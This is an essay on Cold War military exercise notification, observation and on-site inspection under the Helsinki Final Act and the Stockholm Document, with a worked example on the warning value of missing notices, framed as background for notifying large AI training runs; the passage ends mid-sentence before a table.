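# Advance notice and observation of military exercises as confidence-building measures, and whether notice of large AI training runs could do the same work

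## Why states announce military exercises in advance

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed act of openness or restraint by which a state shows others that its military activity is not preparation for attack. The most developed CBMs concern military exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), among them the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, promised to tell one another in advance about manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. They tightened the promise in the Stockholm Document of 1986 and again in the Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, which now belongs to the CSCE's successor, the OSCE. These commitments are politically binding, which means that governments accept them as obligations, but they are not treaties and no court can enforce them. Since the 1980s diplomats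 have called the European measures confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), because they are also meant to be militarily significant and verifiable. Whether states could reassure one another in a similar way by giving notice of large AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data, is a much newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on why the military version works when it does.

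### How an exercise resembles an attack

An army rehearsing a war must take most of the steps it would take to start one. Soldiers leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition, and move towards the ground where they expect to fight. Headquarters and supply units follow them into the field. The order to attack can come after nearly all the activity that a satellite could detect.

In NATO's regular REFORGER exercise, the United States moved one or two divisions, roughly 17,000 to 35,000 soldiers, across the Atlantic (Blackwill and Legro, 1989, *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*). The troops collected weapons from stores in Western Europe and travelled to their wartime positions in West Germany. NATO meant this as practice for defence, but it also put the extra divisions near the border of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

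Soviet exercises had given neighbouring states good reason to worry. Before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union held a huge logistical exercise, NEMAN, for which it called up reservists, mobilised civilian resources and deployed troops and supplies across Poland. Warsaw Pact manoeuvres then served as cover while forces massed in and around Czechoslovakia. In 1980 and 1981, the Soviet Union again held large manoeuvres, this time around Poland during its political crisis, but did not invade. Someone who knew only that a large exercise was under way could hardly have told the two cases apart.

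Misreading also went the other way. Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, describes Western exercises of the early 1980s that NATO governments thought were plainly defensive but that the East saw as possible cover for a surprise attack. The crisis escalated to a Soviet nuclear alert, although researchers still disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were.

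Even exact knowledge of what an army practises may not show whether its intentions are aggressive or defensive. Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, retells a conversation between the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky and Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet military staff. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres on which five black arrows ran into West Germany. He explained that the Soviet Union would not wait for an attack as it had in 1941, so its forces trained for the offensive. The exercises did rehearse an invasion, but Ogarkov regarded that invasion as self-defence.

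### What the four tools can show

European states address this problem through notification, observation, inspection and constraint. These tools differ in how much a neighbour learns from them about capability (what the assembled force could do) and intention (what its government intends to do with it).

Notification is a written notice to all CSCE or OSCE participating States of an exercise's size, place, dates and purpose. A neighbour with good national technical means (its own satellites, aircraft and listening posts) may well find the troops without it. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian researcher and later defence minister, conceded this in a May 1977 paper, where he called such measures a minor supplement to intelligence. The paper is part of *The Belgrade Meeting within the Follow-up of the CSCE* (1977), by Acimovic, Birnbaum and colleagues. The notice adds a stated plan that neighbours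 can compare with what they see. If a government announces 20,000 troops for ten days and satellites find 40,000 still in the field after three weeks, its neighbours can ask about a specific discrepancy. A notice is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that plans an attack can send one too.

The host of an exercise invites foreign officers to observe it and runs a programme for them, so that they can judge at first hand what the troops are practising and whether it fits the notice. Holst wanted observers to be guests of the host and not agents of control, but he also warned that too little information can damage confidence more than none, because officers who feel poorly informed suspect that somebody is hiding something. The main weakness of observation is that the host controls the programme. According to *The Stockholm Talks*, a January 1984 paper from the Heritage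 Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Soviet hosts had given Western observers defective binoculars, kept them in prepared stands and shown them only set pieces.

Better access does not remove the doubt entirely. By the late 1980s the Soviet government said it had adopted a defensive doctrine, and Blackwill and Legro compared what Western visitors saw. In the autumn of 1988 observers saw hardly any defensive action. In June 1989 Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported exercises that were "truly defensive". Soviet training may have changed in between, or it may be hard for observers to tell whether an army is practising attack or defence.

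In an inspection, another state chooses the area and sends a small team, and the host may refuse only when its yearly quota has run out or in force majeure. Inspectors can establish how large a force is in that area on those days, which gives evidence of capability that the host did not select, but the force may grow after they leave. Lundin, who worked on disarmament at the Swedish foreign ministry during the Stockholm negotiations, thinks the permitted inspections were too few for their main value to be warning of surprise attack. He thinks they mattered mostly because states that had resisted on-site inspection now accepted the principle, which gave some sign that they meant to keep the agreement.

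A constraining provision limits how many large exercises a state may hold, or bans those it did not announce long in advance. It is the only one of the four tools that restricts what forces may do, so armies like it least. Blackwill and Legro examined a proposal by Warsaw Pact countries to ban exercises of more than 40,000 troops. They reasoned that larger exercises are harder to distinguish from preparation for war, so a ceiling would make it somewhat easier for analysts to tell the two apart. A state could still get around the ceiling by holding several smaller exercises at once, though that would itself look odd, and reserve divisions could do most of their refresher training well below it. The ceiling would also have limited NATO's training. In 1987, some 35,000 soldiers arriving with REFORGER joined a field exercise of 78,000 in all, and the ceiling would have kept them out of it.

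### The case for notice

James Macintosh collected the early definitions of confidence building in a paper for *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (1984), by Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues. The one that lasted is from Holst and Karen Melander, who wrote in 1977 of communicating "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". In 1983 Holst put more weight on predictability. If governments announce their exercises year after year, their neighbours learn the normal pattern and can notice a real departure from it. Jonathan Alford of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, whose main study of the subject appeared in 1979, similarly thought that confidence-building measures should help to separate "unambiguous signals of hostile intent from the random noise of continuous military activity". He also suggested that they could let states judge intentions directly instead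 of counting capabilities, which looks too hopeful in light of Ogarkov's map.

Advance notice makes exercises less likely to be misread, and theorists also expected it to make them less useful for intimidating other states. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986) reviewed the publicly stated aims of the United States and NATO and listed curbing political intimidation among the core ones, along with preventing miscalculation and making surprise attack less likely. Holst observed in 1977 that political crises erupt suddenly, so a manoeuvre that a government announced well before a crisis is harder to read as a response to it. He therefore wanted 60 days' notice instead of the 21 in the Helsinki Final Act. A longer period would also cover more of the visible preparations, which could otherwise cause alarm before any notice was due.

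Holst also saw a problem with advance notice. A government can send a notice faster than it can stage an exercise, so it might use the notice itself as a threat and apply pressure sooner than before. Holst had no real answer, except that the system would soon collapse if states came to believe that others were abusing it. Governments can also send messages through exercises they announce on time. Clem (2018), in *Military Exercises as Geopolitical Messaging in the NATO-Russia Dynamic*, points out that they signal by where they hold exercises, how large they make them and whether they hold them at all. The United States and South Korea, for example, cancelled their Team Spirit exercise four times in the 1990s to help talks with North Korea. Clem worries that exercises meant to deter can lead the other side to respond with bigger ones nearer the border. Advance notice does little to prevent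 this and, at most, makes it harder to stage an intimidating exercise in the middle of a crisis.

The remaining argument, that notice rules help warn of an attack, depends much less on goodwill. A 1983 alliance document reproduced in Hughes (2024), *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, lists among NATO's objectives for the Stockholm talks making it difficult for the East to comply with the measures and still mount an effective surprise attack. An attacker who gives notice draws attention to the force weeks early and may have to let foreign officers near it. If the attacker doesn't give notice when other states expect it, they can act on the omission. Writing about the Middle East in the volume by Dewitt and colleagues, David Dewitt thought CBMs were unlikely to prevent a war that a government had deliberately chosen, but that breaking one would at least give the defender early warning.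 Blackwill and Legro add a point about limits on exercises that also applies to missing notices. When the other side has plainly broken a rule, a leader who hesitates to mobilise can more easily persuade colleagues and the public to support it.

### The critics' case

In the 1990s, Marie-France Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that enthusiasts had oversold such measures. She concluded that these agreements take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security between states and, like them, can fail. A decade earlier, Macintosh, who was broadly sympathetic, had complained that hardly anybody explained how an exchange of notices was supposed to overcome mistrust and fear.

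A related objection is that states comply when relations are good and stop when notice would matter. If so, compliance results from trust and adds little to it. Holst partly conceded this in 1977, when he wrote that the practice of CBMs would probably reflect, in part, the state of East-West relations. The standard Cold War example is Poland in 1980 and 1981, when the Soviet Union held large manoeuvres without the notice that the Helsinki rules called for, as Blackwill and Legro and *The Stockholm Talks* both record. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has considerably strengthened the objection.

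The Polish case is a little less damaging than it first looks, because notice was missing just when Moscow was threatening a neighbour, so its absence did carry information. But an analyst who took the gap for a sign of imminent attack would have been wrong, since no invasion followed. A warning is also useful only if somebody is willing to act on it. Blackwill and Legro note that before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, NATO did not respond to the indications it had, and West Germany moved an exercise away from the border to avoid provoking anyone.

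There is little evidence that notice builds trust over time. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, found no clearly established causal link between confidence-building measures and the improvement in East-West relations; the measures may have changed perceptions, helped along a change already under way, or been largely irrelevant. Hughes sees little indication that the Cold War regime produced confidence in anyone's benign intent, and argues that it shifted attention from the adversary's intentions to its capabilities. Lundin, who values the measures, also advises extreme caution about crediting them with the end of the Cold War. These doubts mostly leave the argument about alarm intact, because it does not require the two sides to trust each other. It does depend heavily on their giving notice of almost all their harmless exercises, as a simple calculation shows.

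### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 large troop concentrations precede an attack and the other 980 are harmless. Suppose also that states announce 95% of the harmless concentrations, and that attackers announce 30% of theirs as cover. Attackers would then announce 6 concentrations and leave 14 unannounced, while states would announce 931 harmless ones and leave 49 unannounced.

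When a neighbour detects a concentration but does not yet know whether there was a notice, the chance that it ends in attack is 2%. If there was no notice, the chance rises to about 22% (14 of 63 cases). If there was, it falls to about 0.6% (6 of 937).

Now suppose states become careless or secretive about ordinary training and give notice of only 40% of harmless troop concentrations, while attackers behave as before.

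| | Before an attack | Harmless | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of harmless cases notified: notice given | 6 | 931 | 0.6% |
| 95% of harmless cases notified: no notice | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| 40% of harmless cases notified: notice given | 6 | 392 | 1.5% |
| 40% of harmless cases notified: no notice | 14 | 588 | 2.3% |

The missing notice now raises the estimated chance of attack only from 2% to about 2.3%. An attacker is now about 1.2 times as likely as a state with harmless plans to leave out the notice (70% against 60%), compared with 14 times as likely in the first case (70% against 5%). Routine evasion therefore removes most of the warning value of a missing notice, even when the evaders plan no attack and have ordinary motives, such as saving paperwork or keeping a new unit out of sight.

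If attackers also notified 95% of their concentrations, the chance of attack would be 2% with or without a notice, and notification alone would be useless as a warning. This is a good reason to combine it with observers and inspectors, who can check whether the announced exercise is the one taking place. Analysts would also have other evidence, and the results depend on the assumed rate of attacks. Even at 22%, nearly four in five alarms would be false, so a missing notice is better grounds for a question or an inspection than for mobilising an army.

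In 1977, less than two years after Helsinki, Ljubivoje Acimovic told the Belgrade colloquium that some states had reportedly avoided giving notice of major manoeuvres by splitting them into several smaller, coordinated ones, held at the same time or one after another in a single strategic area.

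## The voluntary rules of the Helsinki Final Act, 1975 to 1986

The rules that Acimovic thought some states were evading came out of nearly two years of bargaining in Geneva, where few governments had made military measures their first priority. The Soviet Union wanted a European conference mainly to confirm the borders drawn after 1945, and the East's first concrete proposal, in 1969, contained no military measures. According to the US Department of State's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), an intelligence paper shared with US allies, Moscow came to accept that it needed to agree to some such measures to get a Final Act, and then tried to concede as little as possible. When other delegations proposed 60 days' notice of large manoeuvres, Soviet negotiators suggested 5 days.

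The Soviet delegation's military advisers apparently saw notification as a ploy to help the West position its intelligence-gathering equipment, and they viewed observers in much the same way. At times they could practically overrule their own diplomats. But the Soviet leadership was anxious to finish in the last days of the talks and seems to have excluded the advisers, leaving the armed forces to carry out rules they had never accepted.

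NATO governments had mostly political aims. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) says the allies wanted something concrete in a security text that otherwise contained only declarations. They hoped to discourage the Soviet habit of putting military pressure on other European states, and to give the East European and neutral countries a little more independence. But they left out any measure that would restrict military activity, and the members of NATO's integrated command made sure that no proposal would hamper the plans and exercises for reinforcing Europe.

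The neutral and non-aligned states, among them Yugoslavia, Sweden, Switzerland and Austria, cared most about the content of the measures. They were militarily weak, belonged to no alliance, and had no seat at the force reduction talks that the two alliances were holding in Vienna. Darilek (1998) credits them with championing the measures and says neither superpower really welcomed them. The State Department's analysts, however, called the measures essentially an American invention, and in October 1976 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told his party's Central Committee that the conference had approved them on Soviet initiative. Darilek's account fits the bargaining better. During the Geneva talks the United States was the only NATO member that did not support including notice of troop movements, as distinct from manoeuvres, and the Soviet Union firmly opposed it. All 35 states had to agree,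 so the text could go no further than the most reluctant would accept.

### What the states promised

Under the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, which is part of the Final Act, the participating States "will notify" one another of manoeuvres exceeding 25,000 troops at least 21 days before they start. Amphibious and airborne troops count towards the total, but the rule does not cover purely naval or air exercises. A government that arranges a manoeuvre at shorter notice must announce it "at the earliest possible opportunity". The notice must give the general purpose, the states taking part, the types and numerical strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates. Further detail, such as the components of the forces, is due only "if possible".

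The duty applied to manoeuvres in Europe, so it did not cover American or Canadian territory. A state that extended beyond Europe, which in practice meant the Soviet Union and Turkey, had to notify only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participating State. The Soviet army could therefore exercise around Moscow with any number of troops without giving notice. The states later agreed to extend the zone to the Urals, and *The Stockholm Talks* puts the new depth at ten times the old.

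Nearly everything else was optional. The CSCE states could notify smaller manoeuvres and, "at their own discretion", major troop movements. They promised to invite observers, but only "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decided how many could come and under what conditions. A host did not have to invite anyone to a manoeuvre it had notified, and no state had a right to inspect.

The preamble qualifies even the main promise, describing it as a measure that "rests upon a voluntary basis". Both the United States and the Soviet Union preferred it that way, according to the State Department's paper. NATO took the phrase to mean that governments had freely accepted a commitment that no court would enforce. It could also mean that each government could still decide, case by case, how much to comply. The wording "will notify" favours NATO's reading, but the negotiators had left both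 readings possible.

### The record to 1979

By February 1979 NATO had counted the manoeuvres that each side had notified. It grouped Spain, which had not yet joined the alliance, with the neutral and non-aligned states.

| | NATO members | Warsaw Pact | Neutral and non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres above 25,000 troops notified | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Smaller manoeuvres notified | 15 | 2 | 7 |
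| Large manoeuvres with observers invited | 9 of 13 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 1 |
| Smaller manoeuvres with observers invited | 6 of 15 | 0 of 2 | most |

These figures for both alliances come from NATO, so its judgements of quality deserve some caution. But NATO had good reason to look for breaches, and it concluded that participating States had notified all their manoeuvres above the threshold.

The Soviet Union kept closely to the letter of the rule. NATO (1975) recorded that in the first months after Helsinki the Eastern states gave no notice of exercises and invited no observers. Then, on Sunday 4 January 1976, the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign attachés to tell them about Kavkaz, an exercise of "about 25,000 troops" in the Caucasus. This gave them exactly the 21 days' notice the rule required; telling them on the previous working day would have given them more. A second exercise of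 the same stated size, Sever, followed near Leningrad in June.

The State Department's analysts suspected that both exercises involved well under 25,000 troops and that Moscow had announced them to improve its record. They described Kavkaz as a compromise in which the foreign ministry got an exercise to notify and the defence ministry picked an unimportant one. If they were right, neighbours were notified of manoeuvres that Soviet officers had selected for display, and learned little about normal Soviet training. The analysts found no evidence for a 1975 charge in the Western press that Warsaw Pact countries had deliberately kept exercises just under the threshold.

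The two alliances differed far more over what was optional. Only Hungary, among the Pact countries, notified smaller manoeuvres. It announced one of 10,000 troops a day ahead and one of 15,000 on the day it began. The State Department thought Moscow feared that frequent and detailed Western notices would become a standard it had never agreed to. The Soviet weekly *New Times* insisted in October 1975 that "a voluntary basis is stipulated" for every measure. Among the neutral states, Switzerland refused to notify smaller manoeuvres for security reasons, and Finland notified none. Romania argued for stronger measures more vocally than almost any other state but had neither announced a manoeuvre nor accepted an invitation to one.

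### What observers saw

Observers at NATO manoeuvres generally got briefings, escorts, visits to the exercise area and contact with the troops. Their programmes typically lasted around 8 to 12 hours in the early years, and West Germany offered 40 hours at some exercises from 1977. Observers at Warsaw Pact manoeuvres often had only a few hours. Their hosts briefed them poorly, restricted their movements and put on demonstrations in place of the real exercise. NATO concluded that these observers could not clearly understand the manoeuvre's purpose.

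The East also had a fair complaint about invitations. For manoeuvres in West Germany, NATO hosts invited only representatives already accredited in Bonn, where the Soviet Union had no military attaché in 1975. For Kavkaz, by contrast, Moscow let the five states it invited send officers from home. But the Soviet Union also turned down an invitation in the autumn of 1976, after its new attaché had taken up his post. The State Department's explanation was that Soviet newspapers were attacking NATO's exercises as a threat to détente, so sending an officer to watch them would have looked like approval. Moscow accepted its first invitation in the second half of 1977, and around the same time it began to invite more countries and treat them somewhat better. It still invited no observers to Soviet manoeuvres in East Germany in July 1978 or in Czechoslovakia in February 1979.

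In July 1984 a British defence minister told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact had not invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre since 1979 (Hansard, 1984).

### The American label for REFORGER

The United States also looked for loopholes in the text. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes declassified cables in which State and Defense Department advisers considered how to avoid giving notice of REFORGER. Notice would be discretionary if they called the airlift of troops to Germany a "military movement" rather than a "manoeuvre". The blog's author thinks it unlikely that Washington gave notice of the 1983 exercise, which ended with a rehearsal of nuclear release and alarmed the Soviet military.

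That last step is an inference, since the cables for 1983 were still secret, and some of the earlier record counts against it. NATO's 1979 list of notified manoeuvres includes REFORGER 75, with 32 days' notice, and large American field exercises in Germany in each of the next two years. The allies also mentioned related troop movements in some of their notices. But by 1979 no state on either side had notified a major movement separately from an exercise. This was a serious gap for a neighbour worried about surprise attack, because the arrival of troops near a frontier matters at least as much as what they practise there.

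### Poland and Zapad-81

In August 1980 strikes in Poland led to the creation of Solidarity, a trade union independent of the Communist Party, and the Soviet Union began to threaten intervention. Blackwill and Legro and *The Stockholm Talks* count the Soviet manoeuvres around Poland that winter as a breach, but NATO did not at the time. Its *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (June 1981) confirmed that nobody had notified a manoeuvre between October 1980 and May 1981. However, the report found no indication of any major manoeuvre in Eastern Europe in that period, and said the available evidence did not show that the Soviet activity around Poland required notice.

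NATO's assessment is probably the better guide, because the alliance had good intelligence and no wish to excuse Moscow. Its officials accused the Soviet Union of implicitly violating other parts of the Final Act, including the promise not to threaten force. But a government could put heavy pressure on a neighbour with troop movements, call-ups of reservists and exercises of up to 25,000 men without having to give notice. If no notice was due, other states could not treat its absence as a warning, and Poland is a weaker example of a revealing failure to notify than it is often taken to be.

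Soviet planners did consider the notice rule. In *Report of the Chief of the General Staff of the Czechoslovak Army*, Blahník (1980) informed his defence minister on 3 December 1980 of a plan Marshal Ogarkov had presented. Czechoslovak and Polish divisions would move to assigned places in Poland, and a command exercise would follow. The political leaders had yet to decide whether and when to go ahead. Ogarkov expected the allies to announce the action under the Final Act, but with less than 21 days' notice. The clause on manoeuvres arranged at short notice would have let them argue that this was allowed. Foreign divisions could thus have entered a country in crisis with an announcement that seemed more or less to follow the rules.

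The clearest dispute concerned Zapad-81, a Soviet exercise held from 4 to 12 September 1981 in the Baltic Sea and in the Baltic and Byelorussian military districts. The area was next to Poland, where Solidarity was holding its first congress. Moscow announced the exercise on 14 August, exactly 21 days ahead. In its next half-yearly *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), NATO complained that the notice gave neither the number of troops nor the types of unit. The British government made the same complaint in Parliament, noting that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops had taken part, four times the threshold, and that Moscow had invited no observers (Hansard, 1982). In January 1984 the Reagan administration told the US Congress that the incomplete notice violated a political commitment.

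Western diplomats raised the charge with the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow but got no answer, and by February 1982 Britain had still received no further explanation. Soviet officials could have repeated the argument *New Times* made in 1975, that each of the measures was voluntary, but it is a poor defence of this notice. The Final Act lists numerical strength and type of forces among the things a notice "will contain", and attaches "if possible" only to the additional details. The negotiators would not have needed "if possible" there if the whole list had been optional.

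Leaving the troop number out of the notice for Zapad-81 hid less about Soviet capability than the quarrel over it might suggest, since the Soviet press supplied a figure anyway. The omission was a bigger problem for comparing the announced plan with what satellites found. Even a complete notice would not have made the exercise any less intimidating to the Poles.

The next large case, the Warsaw Pact's Shield-82 exercise in Bulgaria in September 1982, went slightly better. The Bulgarian foreign ministry gave 21 days' notice and put the total at about 60,000 troops. NATO still found the information on forces, participants and area incomplete in its *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1982). Bulgaria invited NATO's attachés in Sofia to a briefing at the defence ministry but not to the exercise.

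### From Helsinki to new talks

While these disputes went on, the CSCE states met in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983 to review the Final Act. They agreed to open a new conference in Stockholm on CSBMs that would apply to all of Europe as far as the Urals. A week after it began in January 1984, NATO members proposed measures that corresponded closely to the weaknesses of the previous nine years. According to the US Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the proposal would have required 45 days' notice at much lower thresholds, annual forecasts, information on where forces were based, invitations to every notified activity, and on-site inspection.

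These ideas predated Zapad-81. At the Belgrade review meeting of 1977 and 1978, Western delegations asked for fuller notices, better treatment of observers and notice of troop movements. The Eastern states, except Romania, replied that two years' experience was too little to justify any change. By 1984 the West could cite a notice that gave no numbers and five years in which the Pact had invited no NATO observers to a major manoeuvre, which made it harder to argue that a voluntary system merely needed time.

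To deal with another problem from Belgrade, the divided manoeuvres that Acimovic had described, the neutral and non-aligned states proposed notice of smaller manoeuvres held close together in time and place under the same command. Western delegations found the wording too vague to apply. They also worried that if exercises were added together for notification, Moscow might add them together under the ceiling it was proposing of 50,000 or 60,000 troops on any manoeuvre. By NATO's account, that ceiling would have restricted only the West. The proposal for combined notice failed, and states could go on dividing a large exercise into parts too small to notify.

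## The Stockholm Document and the first inspections, 1984 to 1990

When delegations from the 35 CSCE states met in Stockholm on 17 January 1984, they had a mandate that favoured the West. At Madrid they had agreed that any new measures must be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and apply to all of Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, traces the idea of more substantial measures to the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in 1978. Leonid Brezhnev accepted the Urals as the boundary in February 1981, which opened a large part of the Soviet army to rules that had previously reached only 250 kilometres inside the Soviet frontier. The mandate left the choice of measures open, and the delegations argued about it for a year and a half.

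### Declarations or inspections

NATO's package contained six practical measures, including on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations in which the states would renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, set up nuclear-weapon-free zones and repeat the promise not to use force. A government can make such promises without letting a foreign officer near its army, and nobody can check them before a war begins. Lundin writes that the head of the Soviet delegation, Oleg Grinevsky, had instructions to muddle through and keep the conference going.

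The Soviet military had a practical reason for resisting anything more. The map of offensive manoeuvres that Marshal Ogarkov showed Grinevsky also had hatched areas along the West German border, where Soviet forces expected to make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov cited these plans as his reason for refusing obligatory notice, exchange of information and any form of control. His forces were rehearsing something close to their real war plan, so a well-placed observer might have learned much of it.

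Western armed forces also had interests to protect. Romania in particular had proposed notice of naval movements, but the United States refused because it wanted its fleets to move freely in the Mediterranean and the North Sea. In Lundin's recollection, many negotiators treated the talks as damage limitation because their governments needed to take part for political reasons but did not want to give up any freedom of action.

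In 1985 the delegations agreed, as a matter of procedure, to concentrate on measures that were militarily significant and verifiable, which in effect removed the nuclear proposals. Working groups took up the details at the end of that year, around the time of Ronald Reagan's first summit with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did most of the mediating. The East got a long restatement of the promise not to use force, though perhaps not in the form it wanted, because the states undertook to keep the promise towards their allies as well as their adversaries. The US Department of State took this as a rejection of the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow had claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries.

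### Why Moscow accepted inspection

A substantial agreement began to look possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept on-site inspection. The Soviet military still opposed this, but according to Lundin, the political leadership gave the military command harsh instructions to accept the measures, and inspection in particular.

Lachowski attributes the breakthrough to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. Lundin thinks Gorbachev gradually came to see isolation as a mistake and expected the Soviet Union to gain more by modernising and joining the international community than by relying on deterrence alone. Jane Sharp made a related argument about conventional arms control in SIPRI (1988), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She expected radical economic reform at home to make Soviet negotiators more flexible and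 more willing to share data and open their territory.

Some Western officials credited NATO's firmness, arguing that the American missiles deployed in Europe from 1983 had made Gorbachev flexible in the separate talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Sharp thought this explanation too simple. It does not fit the timing at Stockholm especially well either. Soviet delegates kept resisting inspection for more than two years after the first missiles arrived. NATO's demand for inspection stayed the same during that time, but the leadership in Moscow changed. Military competition may still have mattered indirectly, if its cost helped persuade the new leaders that they needed a different policy.

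The last dispute was about thresholds. According to *Europe Security Pact Approved*, a Los Angeles Times report from the final day of the talks, NATO accepted higher figures than it had sought and the Soviet side lowered its own slightly. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the Stockholm Document on 22 September. NATO failed to get the yearly exchange of information about the size and location of forces. Grinevsky told reporters he was proud that his country had led the way in "concessions to common sense and peace".

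### What the rules required

The Document came into force on 1 January 1987. The duties grew with the size of the exercise.

| Size of exercise | Duty |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Written notice to all participating States 42 days ahead |
| 17,000 troops | Invitation to observers from all participating States |
| More than 40,000 troops | No exercise unless it is in the calendar due by 15 November of the year before |
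| More than 75,000 troops | No exercise unless announced by 15 November two calendar years before |

States had to give notice of an exercise when the troops formed a division, or at least two brigades or regiments, and exercised under a single operational command. Amphibious landings and parachute drops had lower thresholds of 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers. If the troops themselves had no warning of an exercise, states had to give notice only when it started. This exception suited Western governments, which wanted to keep holding large alerts.

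These rules addressed several complaints about the Helsinki system. The arrival of troops from outside Europe now required notice if it reached the thresholds, so Washington could no longer avoid giving notice of the REFORGER airlift by calling it a movement instead of a manoeuvre. A notice had to give the number of troops from each state, the number and type of divisions, the totals of tanks, heavy guns and helicopters, and the dates, area and tactical purpose of each phase. The Soviet notice for Zapad-81, which left out the number of troops, would clearly not have met these requirements. States also had to mention related activities that were themselves large enough to notify, but this did not address exercises divided into smaller parts.

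Each state could send two observers, so a host might receive as many as 68. The host had to brief them every day, show them the major combat units and continue the programme while the exercise stayed above the threshold. Whenever possible, it also had to let them visit units and talk to commanders and troops. Observers could bring their own binoculars if the host approved them, which was useful after the Western complaints about defective Soviet ones. The host still guided the observers and could keep sensitive sites closed.

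Neighbours could see from the annual calendars roughly where to expect large forces in the coming year. Britain's calendar for 1988, which a minister read into Hansard (1987), included Iron Hammer, an exercise of 25,000 British troops with a West German brigade and a Belgian regiment. The exercise was to start between 28 October and 10 November, last 21 days and take place in an area bounded by four towns in northern Germany. Other governments thus knew almost a year ahead which part of Germany a British armoured division would be in that autumn. Britain also listed 2,800 of its troops for a landing in northern Norway, but marked the entry as voluntary and said it set no precedent.

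The two rules for the largest exercises were mild constraining provisions. A state could still exercise with any number of troops if it planned far enough ahead. The rules were useful because they made it hard to improvise a very large exercise during a crisis. If Zapad-81 involved about 100,000 troops, as Soviet press reports suggested, the Stockholm rule would have required Moscow to announce it by 15 November 1979, nine months before the strikes that produced Solidarity.

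### An inspection, hour by hour

Suppose that at noon on a Monday a Western government suspects the Soviet Union is holding a large unannounced exercise. It sends Moscow a request for inspection, giving its reasons and the coordinates of the area it wants to see, which can be as large as an exercise by a whole army would need. It also gives its preferred point of entry and specifies whether the team will work on the ground, from the air or both. All the other participating States learn of the request.

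Moscow has until noon on Tuesday to reply, and must agree unless it has used up its quota for the year. By midnight on Tuesday, 36 hours after the request, it must let the team into the country. It must then make sure the inspectors can reach the area without delay.

The four inspectors have 48 hours from their arrival in the area. They can split into two groups and can leave and re-enter the area as often as they like. They use their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, while the host supplies lodging and cross-country vehicles and sends officers to accompany them. For a flight, the two governments agree on an aircraft and the inspectors choose the route, height and speed. One inspector may check the navigation instruments at any time, which makes it difficult for the crew to fly the team over the wrong area.

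The host may keep the team out of military installations and other sensitive points, as well as ships, vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors can therefore count tanks but have no right to enter them. To prevent abuse, the Document says that closed areas should be as few and as small as possible. Except for certain installations, a host may not close ground where notifiable exercises can take place. Foreign forces in the area are also open to inspection, so the rule covered American troops in West Germany and Soviet troops in East Germany. The inspecting state must then send its report to all participating States without delay, so that countries without satellites also learn what the team found.

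The request must include reasons because inspection is meant for cases where compliance is in doubt. But a dispute about whether the reasons are valid cannot prevent or delay the inspection. Without that rule, a host could avoid inspection by prolonging the argument until its troops had left. The rule also helps a government that does not want to reveal how its intelligence services spotted the troops.

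### The quota of three

No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. For the Soviet Union this meant inspections of at most three areas a year in a territory that reached from the Polish border to the Urals. The limit made inspection easier for armed forces to accept because it could not turn into permanent surveillance. But after the third visit a state could refuse any more until January, so other governments had good reason to keep one in reserve.

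Allies could have protected one another by using up the inspection quota with friendly visits. Lachowski records that the Warsaw Pact countries declared at Stockholm that they would not inspect each other. This largely removed that worry in the Soviet case, but it also meant that Poland and Hungary, which had good reason to watch Soviet troop movements, would not use their right to inspect.

*Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, overstated the effect of the rules when it claimed that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection. The rules made a hidden concentration riskier, but another state first had to notice it and still have an inspection available. A four-person team could also do little about an attack that came before it arrived. The article was more convincing when it called inspection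 a precedent for nuclear and chemical arms control. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had its own protocol on inspections.

### The first years

American inspectors first visited the Soviet Union in 1987. By late April 1988, according to the British minister in Hansard (1988), the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two, while the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one. The minister said none of the nine inspections had produced evidence of non-compliance.

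Notifications rose sharply at first. Warsaw Pact countries had notified 11 manoeuvres of all sizes between Helsinki and February 1979, and in 1987 alone they held 25 notifiable exercises. Lachowski gives the following figures for the exercises that states carried out under the Document.

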